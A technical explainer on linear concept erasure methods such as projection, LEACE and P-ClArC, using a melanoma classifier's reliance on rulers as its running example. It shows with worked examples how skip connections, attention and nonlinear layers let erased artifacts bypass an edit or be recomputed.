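# Re-derivation of erased information in later layers and through residual connections

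## What erasing an artifact at one layer does

Concept erasure methods edit the activations of a trained neural network so that a simple classifier can no longer extract a chosen piece of information from them. Engineers use these methods on networks that depend on an artifact, an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but should not influence the decision. The edit needs no retraining, only examples labeled for the artifact and one extra operation when the network runs. However, because a network has many layers, removing the artifact from one layer's activations can still leave the final decision dependent on it.

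Artifacts in skin-lesion images are a well-known example. *CAMEO* (2026) notes that a bright measuring ruler recurs in the upper right corner of images in HAM10000, a public collection of dermoscopy images (close-ups of the skin through a magnifying lens). It also cites a finding by Bissoto and colleagues that skin-lesion classifiers stayed accurate when the lesion was missing from the picture, which suggests that they relied on rulers, ink marks, hair and frame borders. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which surgical skin markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores and cut its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly identifies, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

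Watermarks play the same role in everyday photographs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) traced part of one network's evidence for the class "garbage truck" to a watermark in many of the training images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) found a neuron in another image classifier that responds to watermarks and contributes to classes as unrelated as "ox", "safe" and "bulletproof vest".

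Suppose a clinic has a melanoma classifier whose score rises whenever a ruler is in the picture, and the clinic wants to keep the classifier but remove the ruler's influence.

### Hidden states, blocks and probes

The classifier turns an image into a score through a sequence of layers. After each layer it holds a vector of activations, the hidden state h. In a plain network such as VGG-16, an image classifier without shortcuts between its layers, each layer sees only the output of the one before it:

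h_next = f(h)

Most later designs consist of blocks. A block computes something from its input and adds the result to that same input:

h_next = h + f(h)

Here f is the block's branch, which contains convolutions in a residual image network (ResNet) and attention or a feed-forward layer in a transformer. The skip connection carries h unchanged to the addition. After several blocks, the state is the sum of the first state and everything the branches have added since. In a transformer, this sum keeps the same width throughout, and researchers call it the residual stream. Whatever a branch adds to the sum stays there unless a later branch cancels it.

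To test whether a hidden state h contains information about the ruler, one can train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts from h whether the artifact is present, on states from images with and without rulers. If the probe does well, the artifact is linearly readable at that layer, but the network may not use this information.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) compares two VGG-16 skin-cancer classifiers to show that a network can encode an artifact without using it in its decision. One was trained on images without any added artifact. The other was trained with a synthetic microscope lens pasted into 40% of the melanoma images, so it learned the lens as a shortcut. When given images with the lens, both networks encoded it in their early convolutional layers because it was in the picture. From the fourth layer before the output onwards, the clean network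 filtered it out, while the other carried it through to the melanoma score. Linear probes showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the two. The probe's score for the lens in the clean network also rose when the researchers made lens and melanoma coincide more often in the test images, although that network had been trained without the lens. Erasure usually counts as successful when a probe fails, so the same caution applies to the edits below. They make the artifact unreadable at a layer, but their effect on the decision has to be measured separately.

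### Erasure by projection

The simplest edit picks one direction in the space of hidden states and flattens it. Let w be a vector of length 1 that points along the artifact. The edit is

h' = h − (h·w)w

where h·w is the dot product, the length of the state's component along w. The edit subtracts that component and leaves every direction at right angles to w alone. After it, no two states differ along w.

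Anders and colleagues used a close relative of this edit on image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate the states of images with the watermark from those without, scaled its weight vector v to length 1, and inserted the following map after one layer of a VGG-16:

h' = (I − vvᵀ)h + vvᵀz

I is the identity matrix and z is the mean state of the clean images. The only change from the plain projection is that the component along v is set to its average value in clean images instead of to zero, so clean images pass through almost unaltered. The method assumes that the network encodes everything else at right angles to v, which its inventors call a strong assumption. One of their own cases shows how it can fail. In the class "stole", every image with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. At a late layer, the projection mainly reduced the relevance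 of the stole, and the relevance of the corners increased. A direction derived from labelled examples captures everything that separates the two sets of examples, including unwanted differences. The weights never change, so the later layers keep everything they use to respond to a watermark. For this reason, the inventors describe the result as suppression rather than unlearning.

Projecting out a probe's weight vector, a natural choice for w, generally leaves part of the difference δ between the mean state with the artifact and the mean state without it. The remaining difference is δ − (δ·w)w, which is zero only if w is parallel to δ. Probe weights usually are not parallel to δ, because a probe adjusts for correlations among the coordinates, so a fresh probe can use the remainder to detect the artifact.

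Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, trains a probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats the process on what is left. *LEACE* (2023) reports results for this method on part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 of each layer's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

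Projecting out δ itself does suffice for an artifact that is either present or absent. It is just not the gentlest way. LEACE is the smallest affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that does the job:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

- μ is the mean of all hidden states at the layer.
- W is the whitening matrix. It rescales and rotates the centred states so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlations. In symbols it is the pseudoinverse of the square root of their covariance matrix Σ.
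- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened states covary with the artifact label. For a single present-or-absent artifact this is one line.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.

The formula, read from right to left, centres the state h, whitens it, keeps only the part that covaries with the artifact, and converts that part back to the original coordinates. The edit then subtracts the result from h. The clinic needs labels to fit the edit but not to run it, so it can edit the state for a new image without knowing whether the image contains a ruler.

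For a binary artifact and an invertible Σ the formula reduces to something easier to inspect:

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Each state moves along δ, the direction between the two group means. How far it moves depends on its projection onto a different direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which accounts for correlations among coordinates. "Smallest" here refers to the mean squared distance between a state and its edited version, and *LEACE* proves that the same formula is optimal for every norm that comes from an inner product.

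A small example from the paper shows why LEACE changes the representation less than an orthogonal projection does. Let x₁ and the label z be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. An orthogonal projection has to delete x₂, which moves the representation by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, the part of x₂ that is independent of the label, which moves it by only 1. A probe predicts the label equally badly after either edit.

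### What the guarantee covers

Hidden states are linearly guarded if no linear predictor can predict the artifact from them with lower convex loss than a constant predictor. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the mean hidden state is the same for every value of the artifact label. Equivalently, every coordinate of the state has zero covariance with the label.

One direction takes a few lines. Let η(h) = b + Ah be any linear predictor and L(η, z) a loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the value of the function at the average. Applied within each group z, this gives

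E[L(b + Ah, z)] ≥ E[L(b + A·E[h | z], z)]

If the group means E[h | z] all equal the overall mean μ, the right-hand side becomes E[L(b + Aμ, z)]. b + Aμ is the same for every input, so every linear predictor does at best as well as some constant predictor.

The converse follows from the gradient of a logistic probe's loss. At the best constant prediction, the gradient with respect to the weights is minus the covariance between state and label, which for a binary artifact is proportional to δ. If the means differ, the gradient is nonzero, so a small step in the weights lowers the loss and the states are not guarded.

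The edit makes the means exactly equal on the sample used to compute μ and Σ, but how close they are on new images depends on how well the sample represents those images.

The theorem covers only linear predictors at the edited layer. Later layers apply thresholds, products and normalisations, so the network does not act as a linear predictor on its hidden states. The general argument in *LEACE* requires a family of classifiers that is expressive enough relative to the network. If no classifier in that family can predict the artifact better than a constant, the network cannot use the artifact. Linear classifiers are not expressive enough when several nonlinear layers remain. The edit also changes the distribution of states at every later layer, so concept scrubbing, the procedure for erasing at all layers, fits its edits one after another.

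### An example with two coordinates

A hidden state with two coordinates, (a, u), is enough to illustrate all of this. The first, a, is +1 with the artifact and −1 without it. The second, u, is +3 or −3 with the artifact and +1 or −1 without it. The four possible states are equally likely.

| Artifact | States before the edit | States after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Present | (+1, +3) and (+1, −3) | (0, +3) and (0, −3) |
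| Absent | (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) | (0, +1) and (0, −1) |

Before the edit, the group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a probe that uses the sign of a is always correct. The overall mean is (0, 0) and δ is (2, 0). The variances of a and u are 1 and 5, and their covariance is zero because the sign of u is random in both groups. The fraction in the binary form of LEACE is therefore a/2, so the edit subtracts (a, 0) and r(a, u) = (0, u). The orthogonal projection along w = (1, 0) gives the same result because a and u are uncorrelated.

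Both group means are now (0, 0), so by the theorem the states are linearly guarded. A logistic probe trained on them has zero weight on u and predicts a probability of one half for every state, with a cross-entropy of ln 2, about 0.69.

Yet a person who knows how the example works can do better with a handwritten rule. The rule "artifact present if u > 2" is wrong only for (0, −3), one of the four states, so it is 75% accurate. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. Used as a logistic score, u − 2 assigns −5 to (0, −3), a very confident mistake, and its average cross-entropy is about 1.42, twice that of the constant. Accuracy counts that mistake as one error, however confident it is. A probe that minimises cross-entropy will therefore not find the rule.

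In the 2023 experiments in *LEACE*, the edit removed gender from BERT's last-layer representations of short biographies, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. A single linear classifier that predicted professions directly from the edited states still treated women and men differently. The typical difference between their true positive rates (the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to it) fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited states raised the difference to 0.158. Giving women and men the same mean representation overall does not guarantee that their means match within each profession, or that the classifier treats them equally when it picks the highest-scoring profession.

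In a deep network, an artifact erased at one layer can return in two ways. The first is recomputation: later layers make the artifact linearly readable again from information that the edit left in place, such as the size of u. The second is bypass: the artifact reaches later layers by a path that the edit did not touch, such as a skip connection around the edited branch.

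## Where to place the edit so that no connection carries the artifact past it

An artifact cannot bypass the edits if every path from the input to the output goes through an edited point. An engineer can check this from the network's architecture before running any experiment. In VGG-16, any edit between two layers meets this condition because the layers form a single chain. In a residual network, information can go through the branch or along the skip connection at each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks, has 65,536 paths, and an edit inside one branch interrupts only half of them.

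### Three edit sites in a residual block

Recall that a residual block adds the output of its branch F to its own input:

h_next = h + F(h)

Many branches begin with a normalisation N, which rescales each state to a standard size, so that F(h) = G(N(h)), with G for the rest of the branch. Let Q = I − wwᵀ be the projection that removes the artifact direction w. An engineer can apply it in three places:

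- to the branch output: h_next = h + Q F(h)
- to the normalised input of the branch: h_next = h + G(Q N(h))
- to the sum: h_next = Q(h + F(h))

To compare them, we define the artifact coordinate as the average of h·w over images with a ruler minus its average over images without one. If this coordinate is 0.6 in the incoming state and the branch adds 0.4, the block outputs 1.0 when there is no edit.

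Editing the branch output removes the 0.4, but the skip connection still delivers 0.6.

Editing the normalised input also leaves the 0.6 in the skip connection, and the branch may add to it. If the branch computed its 0.4 entirely from the artifact coordinate, it now writes nothing and the total is 0.6. If half of the 0.4 came from other traces of the ruler, such as its evenly spaced ticks, the branch still writes 0.2 and the total is 0.8.

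Editing the sum leaves an artifact coordinate of 0 along w. All later layers depend on the block only through this vector, so nothing that earlier layers wrote along w reaches them. A later branch can still recompute the artifact coordinate from other features, and no choice of edit site within the block prevents this.

The theorem on linear guarding leads to the same conclusion for LEACE. The difference between the group means after the block is the difference in the skip plus the difference in the branch output:

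δ_next = δ_h + δ_F

Applying LEACE to the branch output sets δ_F to zero. A linear probe trained on the branch output then fails, but a probe trained on the sum can still use δ_h.

Editing the branch output can even increase the artifact. Suppose the artifact coordinate is 0.6 in the skip and −0.6 in the branch output, because the network learned to filter the ruler out at this block. The coordinate of the unedited sum is 0, but projecting w out of the branch output removes the correction and leaves 0.6. An engineer should therefore measure the artifact in the skip and in the sum before deciding that a branch is responsible for it.

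Edits to branch outputs do work if they cover everything that writes to the residual stream. A projection of a sum equals the sum of the projections:

Q(h₀ + F₁ + F₂ + …) = Qh₀ + QF₁ + QF₂ + …

Removing w from the first state h₀ and from every branch output has the same effect as removing it from the sum after every block. This holds only if w is the same everywhere, so it fails if the engineer fits a separate direction at each layer.

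### Transformers

Most current language models and image transformers normalise before the branch, as in the block above. Each layer usually contains two such blocks, one with an attention branch and one with a feed-forward branch, so it has two sums. In Pythia, a family of language models, the two branches instead take the same incoming state in parallel, each through its own normalisation. An edit at only one normalisation leaves the other branch with the original state.

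The scrubbing experiments in *LEACE* placed their edits after the normalisation at each transformer block's input. Even if such edits cover every branch, they leave at least one route open, because the output layer computes its predictions from a normalised copy of the residual sum, and that sum still contains the artifact coordinate of the original input. Closing this route requires another edit just before the output layer.

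In code, it is easy to confuse the normalised input with the sum. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how indirect cues to a user's race, gender or age change the movies that a language model recommends. To suppress a cue, they estimated its direction v and applied the map

h' = (I − αvvᵀ)h

With α = 1 the map deletes the component along v, and with larger values it reverses the component's sign. The paper describes this as projecting the direction out of the residual stream, but the edit runs as a hook, here a function that the program calls just before the normalisation that follows attention. The standard code for Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models saves the state for the skip connection before it calls this normalisation. Unless the hook overwrites that state in memory, only the feed-forward branch receives the edited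 version, and the skip connection adds the original back afterwards.

The results fit this reading but do not establish it. In conversations with cues to both race and age, the edit lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's recommendations associated with a race by 0.059 at α = 1 and by 0.128 at α = 5. A copy of the cue in the skip could explain why overshooting helped. In the numerical example, suppose the branch writes two thirds of the coordinate it receives. At α = 2.5 it would write 0.6 × (1 − 2.5) × ⅔ = −0.6, which would cancel the skip's 0.6.

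Strong edits also disturb a model regardless of which direction they remove. At α = 5, removing a random direction by the same amount shifted the content of the recommendations, although it did not reproduce the drop in race-associated movies. Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still recover the cue from the residual stream after the edit, so how much of the cue remained is unknown.

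BERT normalises after the addition:

h_next = N(h + F(h))

The next branch and the next skip connection both start from this normalised sum, so one edit directly after the normalisation covers both. An edit between the addition and the normalisation also interrupts every path through the block, but the normalisation then divides each state by its own spread, which can separate the group means that the edit made equal.

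### Residual image networks and long skips

A standard ResNet block applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, after the addition. The best place to edit is after the ReLU, where the next branch and the next skip begin. An edit before the ReLU affects the same paths, but the ReLU can then make equal means unequal again. A small disadvantage of editing after the ReLU is that the projection can produce negative values, which later layers never received during training. In blocks that reduce the resolution, the skip applies a small convolution to h instead of passing it on unchanged. That convolution can move the artifact to other channels, so a direction fitted before such a block does not apply after it.

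Other image networks, such as DenseNet, have skips that span many layers. DenseNet concatenates features instead of adding them, and each layer in a dense block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. If an engineer edits one layer's output, later layers still receive the artifact from the layers before it. If the engineer edits the combined input of one layer, the next layer still receives the original features. Between dense blocks, a transition layer compresses all the features into a smaller set. Every path goes through this layer, so the artifact can't bypass an edit made directly after it.

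U-Net, a common design for outlining lesions and organs in medical images, first reduces the resolution of its features in several steps and then restores it. At each resolution, a long skip copies features from the first half of the network to the second. These skips carry fine detail, such as the ticks of a ruler, around the middle layer, so that layer is not a bottleneck. An engineer has to edit the middle layer and all the long skips, or else edit after the last skip has joined. Separate LEACE edits are enough for a linear guarantee where the paths meet, provided that each one equalises the group means in its own features, because the combined vector then has equal group means too.

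### Pruned units

Some engineers prune an artifact by setting the units that respond to it to zero, instead of projecting it out. They would choose a unit like the watermark neuron that Dreyer and colleagues found in an image classifier. Pruning a unit is a projection along a single coordinate axis, and skip connections affect it in the same way.

Suppose the ruler raises one channel of a ResNet by 0.6 in the incoming state and the branch adds another 0.4. Zeroing this channel in the branch output leaves 0.6, because the skip connection adds the incoming 0.6 to the sum. To clear the channel at that point, the engineer has to zero it after the addition. A later branch can still write to it, so removing it permanently requires zeroing it in every layer that writes to it. These layers are the branches of all blocks that share the same set of channels, and the layer that feeds the first of those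 blocks.

Units in the middle of a branch have no matching channel in the skip connection. A unit between the two convolutions of a ResNet branch, or inside the feed-forward layer of a transformer, affects the sum of branch and skip only through the layer that follows it. Zeroing the unit removes its own contribution but leaves the other units in the branch and the whole skip connection unchanged, so a large drop in its activation is weak evidence that the artifact is gone.

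### Tokens and image locations outside the edit

The sum is a complete edit site only if the engineer edits it at every position. A transformer holds one hidden state for each token, which is a piece of text or a patch of an image, and attention moves information between them. The attention output at position i is a weighted sum over positions j:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and V is a learned matrix. If an edit removes the artifact only from hᵢ, the next attention branch can copy it back from the other positions.

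For example, many image transformers compute the class from one special token. Suppose the clinic projects the ruler out of this token only, and the image patches showing the ruler still have an artifact coordinate of 1. If the next attention branch gives these patches a quarter of its weight and copies the coordinate unchanged, it adds 0.25 to the edited token. Editing one token is safe only after the last attention branch, because tokens exchange no information after that point.

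The same problem occurs in language models at the last token of a prompt, where researchers often take measurements. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of a cue there because attention in earlier layers had already mixed information from the whole prompt into that token. Attention in later layers continues this mixing, so it can bring the cue back from earlier tokens if the edit covers only the last one. During text generation, the program saves time by storing the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens. If the engineer switches the edit on only after the model has processed the prompt, the stored vectors still contain the artifact, and attention can use them for every new token.

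Convolutions move information more slowly. A 3×3 convolution combines each location with its eight neighbours, so after four such layers at full resolution, a single pixel can affect a 9×9 area. A clinic that edits only the corner where rulers usually appear would miss rulers elsewhere and traces that have already spread beyond that corner. Most image classifiers average the states over all locations at the end. On a 7×7 grid, ten unedited locations with an artifact coordinate of 1 would leave 10/49, or about 0.2, in the average.

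### Where P-ClArC inserts its projection

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) is the full name of the method that Anders and colleagues used to suppress watermarks in VGG-16. It projects along v, the weight vector of a linear classifier for the artifact, which researchers call a concept activation vector. The projection p becomes an extra layer between layer l, where the engineer fitted v, and layer l + 1:

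f' = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_{l+1} ∘ p ∘ f_l ∘ … ∘ f₁

The symbol ∘ means that each function takes the output of the function to its right. Anders and colleagues tested feature layers 0, 4 and 10 of VGG-16 separately. Because the layers form a chain, the projection covers every path.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the same insertion for deep networks in general. They split the network into a feature extractor, which ends at layer l, and a head, which computes the class from the extractor's output, and put the projection between the two. Their formula contains no skip connection, but it still determines where the projection belongs in a residual network, because the head must be able to compute the class from the extractor's output alone. This is possible after an addition but not inside a branch, where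 the head would also need the copy of h in the skip connection. "Between layer l and layer l + 1" therefore has to mean between two blocks. Attaching the projection to a convolution inside a branch raises no error, but the skip connection carries the artifact past the edit.

Merging the projection into the next layer's weights carries a similar risk. Anders and colleagues derive the merged form for a logistic regression with weights u and bias b:

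u' = (I − vvᵀ)u and b' = b + (u·v)(v·z)

Here z is the mean clean state. In a chain, merging the projection into the next layer is equivalent to adding an extra layer, because only the next layer uses the state. In a residual block, the skip connection also uses the state, so merging the projection into the first layer of a branch edits only that branch's input and leaves the skip connection's input unchanged.

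How the engineer computes v also affects what gets past the edit. Delzer and Bender prefer to use the covariance between states and artifact labels, divided by the variance of the labels, rather than the classifier's weights. For a present-or-absent artifact, this ratio is exactly δ, so projecting it out makes the group means equal. They recommend computing it from images of a single class so that v does not pick up features of the classes. However, the artifact may produce a different mean difference in other classes.

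In a convolutional network, v can have a separate entry for every channel at every location, or one entry per channel if the engineer first takes the average or maximum over locations. With separate entries, a direction learned from rulers in the upper right corner has little weight elsewhere, so projecting it out would barely affect the signal from a ruler at the lower left. If v has one entry per channel, the engineer can apply the same projection at every location.

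The right depth differs between artifacts. In VGG-16, Anders and colleagues used heatmaps to check which image regions v responded to. For a laptop lid that always appeared from the same angle, v captured the whole outline at layer 4 but only the corners at layer 10. For a mannequin's head, whose place and pose varied, v mixed the head with the clothing at layer 4 and isolated it much better at layer 10. With a residual network, an engineer can use the same check to compare the boundaries between blocks. At the latest of these sites, after the final averaging over locations, the artifact cannot bypass the edit through skip connections or other positions. However, the laptop lid result suggests that v may poorly capture a simple artifact in a fixed place that late in the network.

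One of the main tests of P-ClArC cannot detect a bypass. For the mannequin's head at layer 4, Anders and colleagues added v to the hidden states of images from many classes. The average score of the correct class, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the projection restored it to 0.87. Because they added the artifact at the layer they were editing, it could reach the output only through the edit. The same test could succeed inside a residual branch even if the skip connection carried real artifacts past the edit, so a test for bypass has to start with the artifact in the input image.

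If the engineer retrains the network after inserting the projection, Delzer and Bender advise freezing all layers before it. Otherwise those layers may learn to encode the artifact along a direction that v does not cover. Freezing them is not enough if the projection is inside a branch, because the later layers can still learn to use the copy carried by the skip connection.

| Edit site | Artifact coordinate directly after the edited block (0.6 in the skip, 0.4 from the branch) | What still passes |
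|---|---|---|
| Branch output | 0.6 | Everything already in the skip |
| Normalised input of the branch | 0.6 plus what the branch now writes | The skip's copy, which later branches and the output layer can use |
| One channel of the branch output, set to zero | 0.6 in that channel | The same channel of the skip, and any other channels that encode the artifact |
| Sum, at all positions | 0 | Nothing through this block, but long skips around it remain open |
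| Sum, at one token or location only | 0 there | Copies at other positions, which attention or convolutions can bring back |
| P-ClArC between two blocks, at all positions | 0 along v | Any part of the artifact that v does not capture |
| Middle layer of a U-Net | Does not apply | Features on the long skips |

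## How later layers recompute an artifact that was projected out

If an edit covers every path through the network, later layers receive nothing but the edited state h'. The data-processing inequality then limits what they can recover. For any function g that they compute,

I(g(h'); z) ≤ I(h'; z)

Here z is the artifact label, and I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Later layers cannot create information about the ruler, so if the ruler becomes readable again, the edit must have left that information in h'. If a skip connection carries the original state h past the edit, later layers compute g(h', h), and the bound rises from I(h'; z) to I(h; z).

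Mutual information measures everything an observer with unlimited computing power could extract from the state, but a linear probe may be able to extract much less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information for a chosen family of predictors as the amount by which the family's lowest achievable average log loss falls when the predictors receive the state. For linear probes, usable information is zero when the states are linearly guarded.

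Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a practical text classifier can predict the topic only from the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information. Later layers recompute an artifact in the same way.

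### What remains when the group means are equal

For a present-or-absent artifact, LEACE removes only one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states. If the states with and without the artifact follow normal distributions with the same covariance, later layers cannot distinguish them after this removal, because LEACE makes their means equal and the two distributions become identical. Hidden states rarely meet this condition.

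The groups can differ in spread, as with u in the two-coordinate example, which is ±3 with the artifact and ±1 without it. An affine edit h' = Ah + b turns each group's covariance Σ_z into AΣ_zAᵀ, so the difference between the groups becomes

A(Σ₁ − Σ₀)Aᵀ

Since A flattens only one direction, most of this difference usually survives. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports this in DINOv2, an image transformer that they trained to classify birds on land or water backgrounds. After they used LEACE to erase the background at the ninth block, the group means were equal, but the covariances still had different orientations, and linear probes could predict the background again within two layers.

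Correlations between features can also survive the projection. Suppose hospital A takes warm-toned photographs and uses rulers only for close-ups, while hospital B takes cool-toned photographs and uses rulers only for wide shots. Let p be +1 for warm and −1 for cool, and let q be +1 for close and −1 for wide. Then p equals q with a ruler and −q without one. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, p and q each have mean zero both with and without a ruler, so neither alone predicts whether a ruler is present. But their product is +1 with a ruler and −1 without. A layer with gated units, which multiply one feature by another, can compute this product directly. A ReLU layer can instead compute |p + q|, which is 2 with a ruler and 0 without.

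Two distributions can differ even when their means and covariances are equal. Suppose a coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability when the artifact is present. When the artifact is absent, the coordinate is 0 half of the time and otherwise √2 or −√2 with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both groups, but the average absolute value is 1 with the artifact and 0.71 without it.

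In a transformer, an edit fitted to an average over tokens can leave more information about the artifact behind. Suppose that two tokens have artifact coordinates of +1 and −1 when the ruler is present and 0 and 0 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, but an attention branch that gives the first token more weight makes the ruler readable again. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, note that their LEACE edit had this limitation. They erased the spatial extent of galaxies from the average over tokens after the first block, but it was linearly readable again after the next block's attention. They leave open whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

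### Recomputing the artifact from u

After LEACE, the states in the two-coordinate example are (0, u). A residual block needs only two ReLU units to restore the first coordinate a. One unit computes ReLU(u) and the other ReLU(−u), and their sum is |u|:

ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|

The next layer of the branch subtracts 2 and writes the result into the first coordinate. The skip connection then adds the edited state.

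| Artifact | Edited state | ReLU(u) | ReLU(−u) | Branch writes into a | State after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (0, +3) | 3 | 0 | +1 | (+1, +3) |
| Present | (0, −3) | 0 | 3 | +1 | (+1, −3) |
| Absent | (0, +1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | (−1, +1) |
| Absent | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

The last column contains the same four states as before the edit. The difference between the group means is (2, 0) again, and a classifier head that adds 0.5a to the melanoma score adds the same amounts as it originally did. The mutual information with the artifact was 1 bit throughout, because |u| determines the label. The information a linear probe could use fell from 1 bit to 0 at the edit and returned to 1 bit after the block.

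The edit's effect on the final score depends on what the branch does without the edit. The branch's weights are frozen, so it also adds |u| − 2 to the original states. This adds +1 to +1 or −1 to −1, so the head receives ±2 without the edit and ±1 with it, and the edit halves the artifact's influence. If the branch also subtracts the incoming a, the block outputs |u| − 2 with or without the edit, so the score doesn't change. The same is true in a chain such as VGG-16 if the next layer computes the artifact only from u.

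Making the artifact linearly readable takes even less. A single unit, ReLU(u), has an average of 1.5 with the artifact and 0.5 without it. The reason is an identity that Fel and colleagues use in their analysis:

ReLU(t) = ½t + ½|t|

If t has the same mean in both groups, so does the first term. The average of the second term depends on how far t typically lies from zero. For a normally distributed t with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average output of the unit is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. So if the input to such a unit is more spread out in one group, its average output is higher in that group, even if its weights are random. The decision changes only if later weights use this difference.

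### Where the leftover information comes from

An ordinary ReLU unit can produce a coordinate like u. Suppose a unit in an earlier layer adds the artifact signal a, which is ±1, to another feature b, which is ±2 independently of the artifact. Its output, ReLU(a + b), is 3 or 1 when b is +2 and always 0 when b is −2, so it depends on the artifact only in images where b is +2.

Suppose another coordinate of the same state still contains a exactly. LEACE then subtracts the artifact's average effect on the unit, which is 0.5a. The edited outputs are 2.5 and −0.5 with the artifact, and 1.5 and 0.5 without it. Both groups now have mean 1, but the outputs lie 1.5 away from this mean with the artifact and 0.5 away without it. Subtracting 1 from each output and doubling the result recovers the values of u, which are ±3 with the artifact and ±1 without it.

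Fel and colleagues derive the general form. For any a and b, half the difference that the sign of a makes to the unit is

½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a + b)] = ½a + ½ sign(a) sign(b) min(|a|, |b|)

Linear erasure can remove the term ½a. The other term depends on whether a and b have the same sign. If b is positive and negative equally often, whatever the artifact's value, this term has zero covariance with a, so linear erasure leaves it in place. A later layer that also receives b can combine b with this remaining term to compute the sign of a.

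This leftover exists even before training. Fel and colleagues erased a feature from the hidden states of small, randomly initialised ReLU networks. A linear probe could then predict nothing about the feature, but a small neural network given the same states explained 94–95% of its variance. When they trained the ReLU networks and refitted the erasure often, the nonlinear part grew from 8–9% of the size of the hidden state to 27–29%. It grew to only 11–13% when the classifier after the edit was linear and so could not use it. A clinic that edits a finished classifier without retraining it will not cause this growth, but it still has to deal with any nonlinear traces from the original training.

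### Normalisation alone can be enough

Later layers can recompute the artifact even without ReLU units. Add a third coordinate with the fixed value 1 to the edited state, which becomes (0, u, 1), and divide the state by its length, √(u² + 1):

- with the artifact, the length is √10 and the third coordinate becomes 1/√10, or about 0.32
- without the artifact, the length is √2 and the third coordinate becomes 1/√2, or about 0.71

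A linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 on the third coordinate now separates the groups perfectly. This coordinate was the same for every image before the division, but now it depends on u, because a larger u makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks the constant more.

RMSNorm, which is common in language models, performs this division and then multiplies by the square root of the number of coordinates. Standard layer normalisation first subtracts the average of the coordinates. After standard layer normalisation, the third coordinate in the example averages about 0.36 with the artifact and 0.97 without it, so the group means still differ.

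Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, use the same effect to solve the XOR problem, which no linear classifier can solve. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. Ni and colleagues rotate the points by 45 degrees and set each vertical coordinate to 0.5, which puts the first class at horizontal position 0 and the second at about ±0.71. They then divide each point by its length, and the vertical coordinate becomes 1 for the first class and about 0.58 for the second. They also prove that linear layers and layer normalisation can together fit any two-class labelling of m points, with three neurons per layer and a number of normalisation layers that grows in proportion to m.

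In a transformer that normalises before each branch, this division is the first nonlinear step after an edit to the residual sum. In a wide network, a single coordinate has little effect on the others. If a thousand other coordinates each contribute 1 to the squared length, a change in u from ±1 to ±3 shrinks them by about 0.4%. Normalisation matters more when the artifact changes the spread of many coordinates, or of a few very large ones.

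### Features that predict the artifact

Artifacts rarely occur alone, so even if the clinic removes the ruler's direction completely, edge texture, image framing and a hospital's colour cast can together still indicate that a ruler is in the picture.

Let r be +1 for images with a ruler and −1 for those without, and let the colour coordinate c be +1 for warm images and −1 for cool ones. Suppose rulers appear in half of the images, and c matches r in 80% of images with a ruler and 80% of those without. Projecting out the direction of r sets r to 0 and leaves c unchanged, so a linear probe can still predict the ruler from the colour with 80% accuracy. If texture and framing are just as informative as colour and the errors of the three features are independent, their majority vote is correct in about 90% of images.

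LEACE changes the colour coordinate too, because its group means differ. It replaces c with

c' = c − 0.6r

With a ruler, c' is 0.4 in 80% of images and −1.6 in the rest. Without a ruler, it is −0.4 in 80% of images and 1.6 in the rest. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 0.64, so matching their covariances would not help. But the four values are all different, so three ReLU units can recover whether a ruler is present without error. The original colour coordinate allowed only 80% accuracy. The edit subtracted an amount that depends on r, which put exact information about the ruler into the colour coordinate. Real colour casts vary continuously, which would blur these values and make the recovery less precise.

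A linear score can still retain some information here, because the guarantee covers only convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point for AUROC, the share of pairs in which the image with the artifact scores higher than the one without. In this example, c' ranks 64% of pairs correctly.

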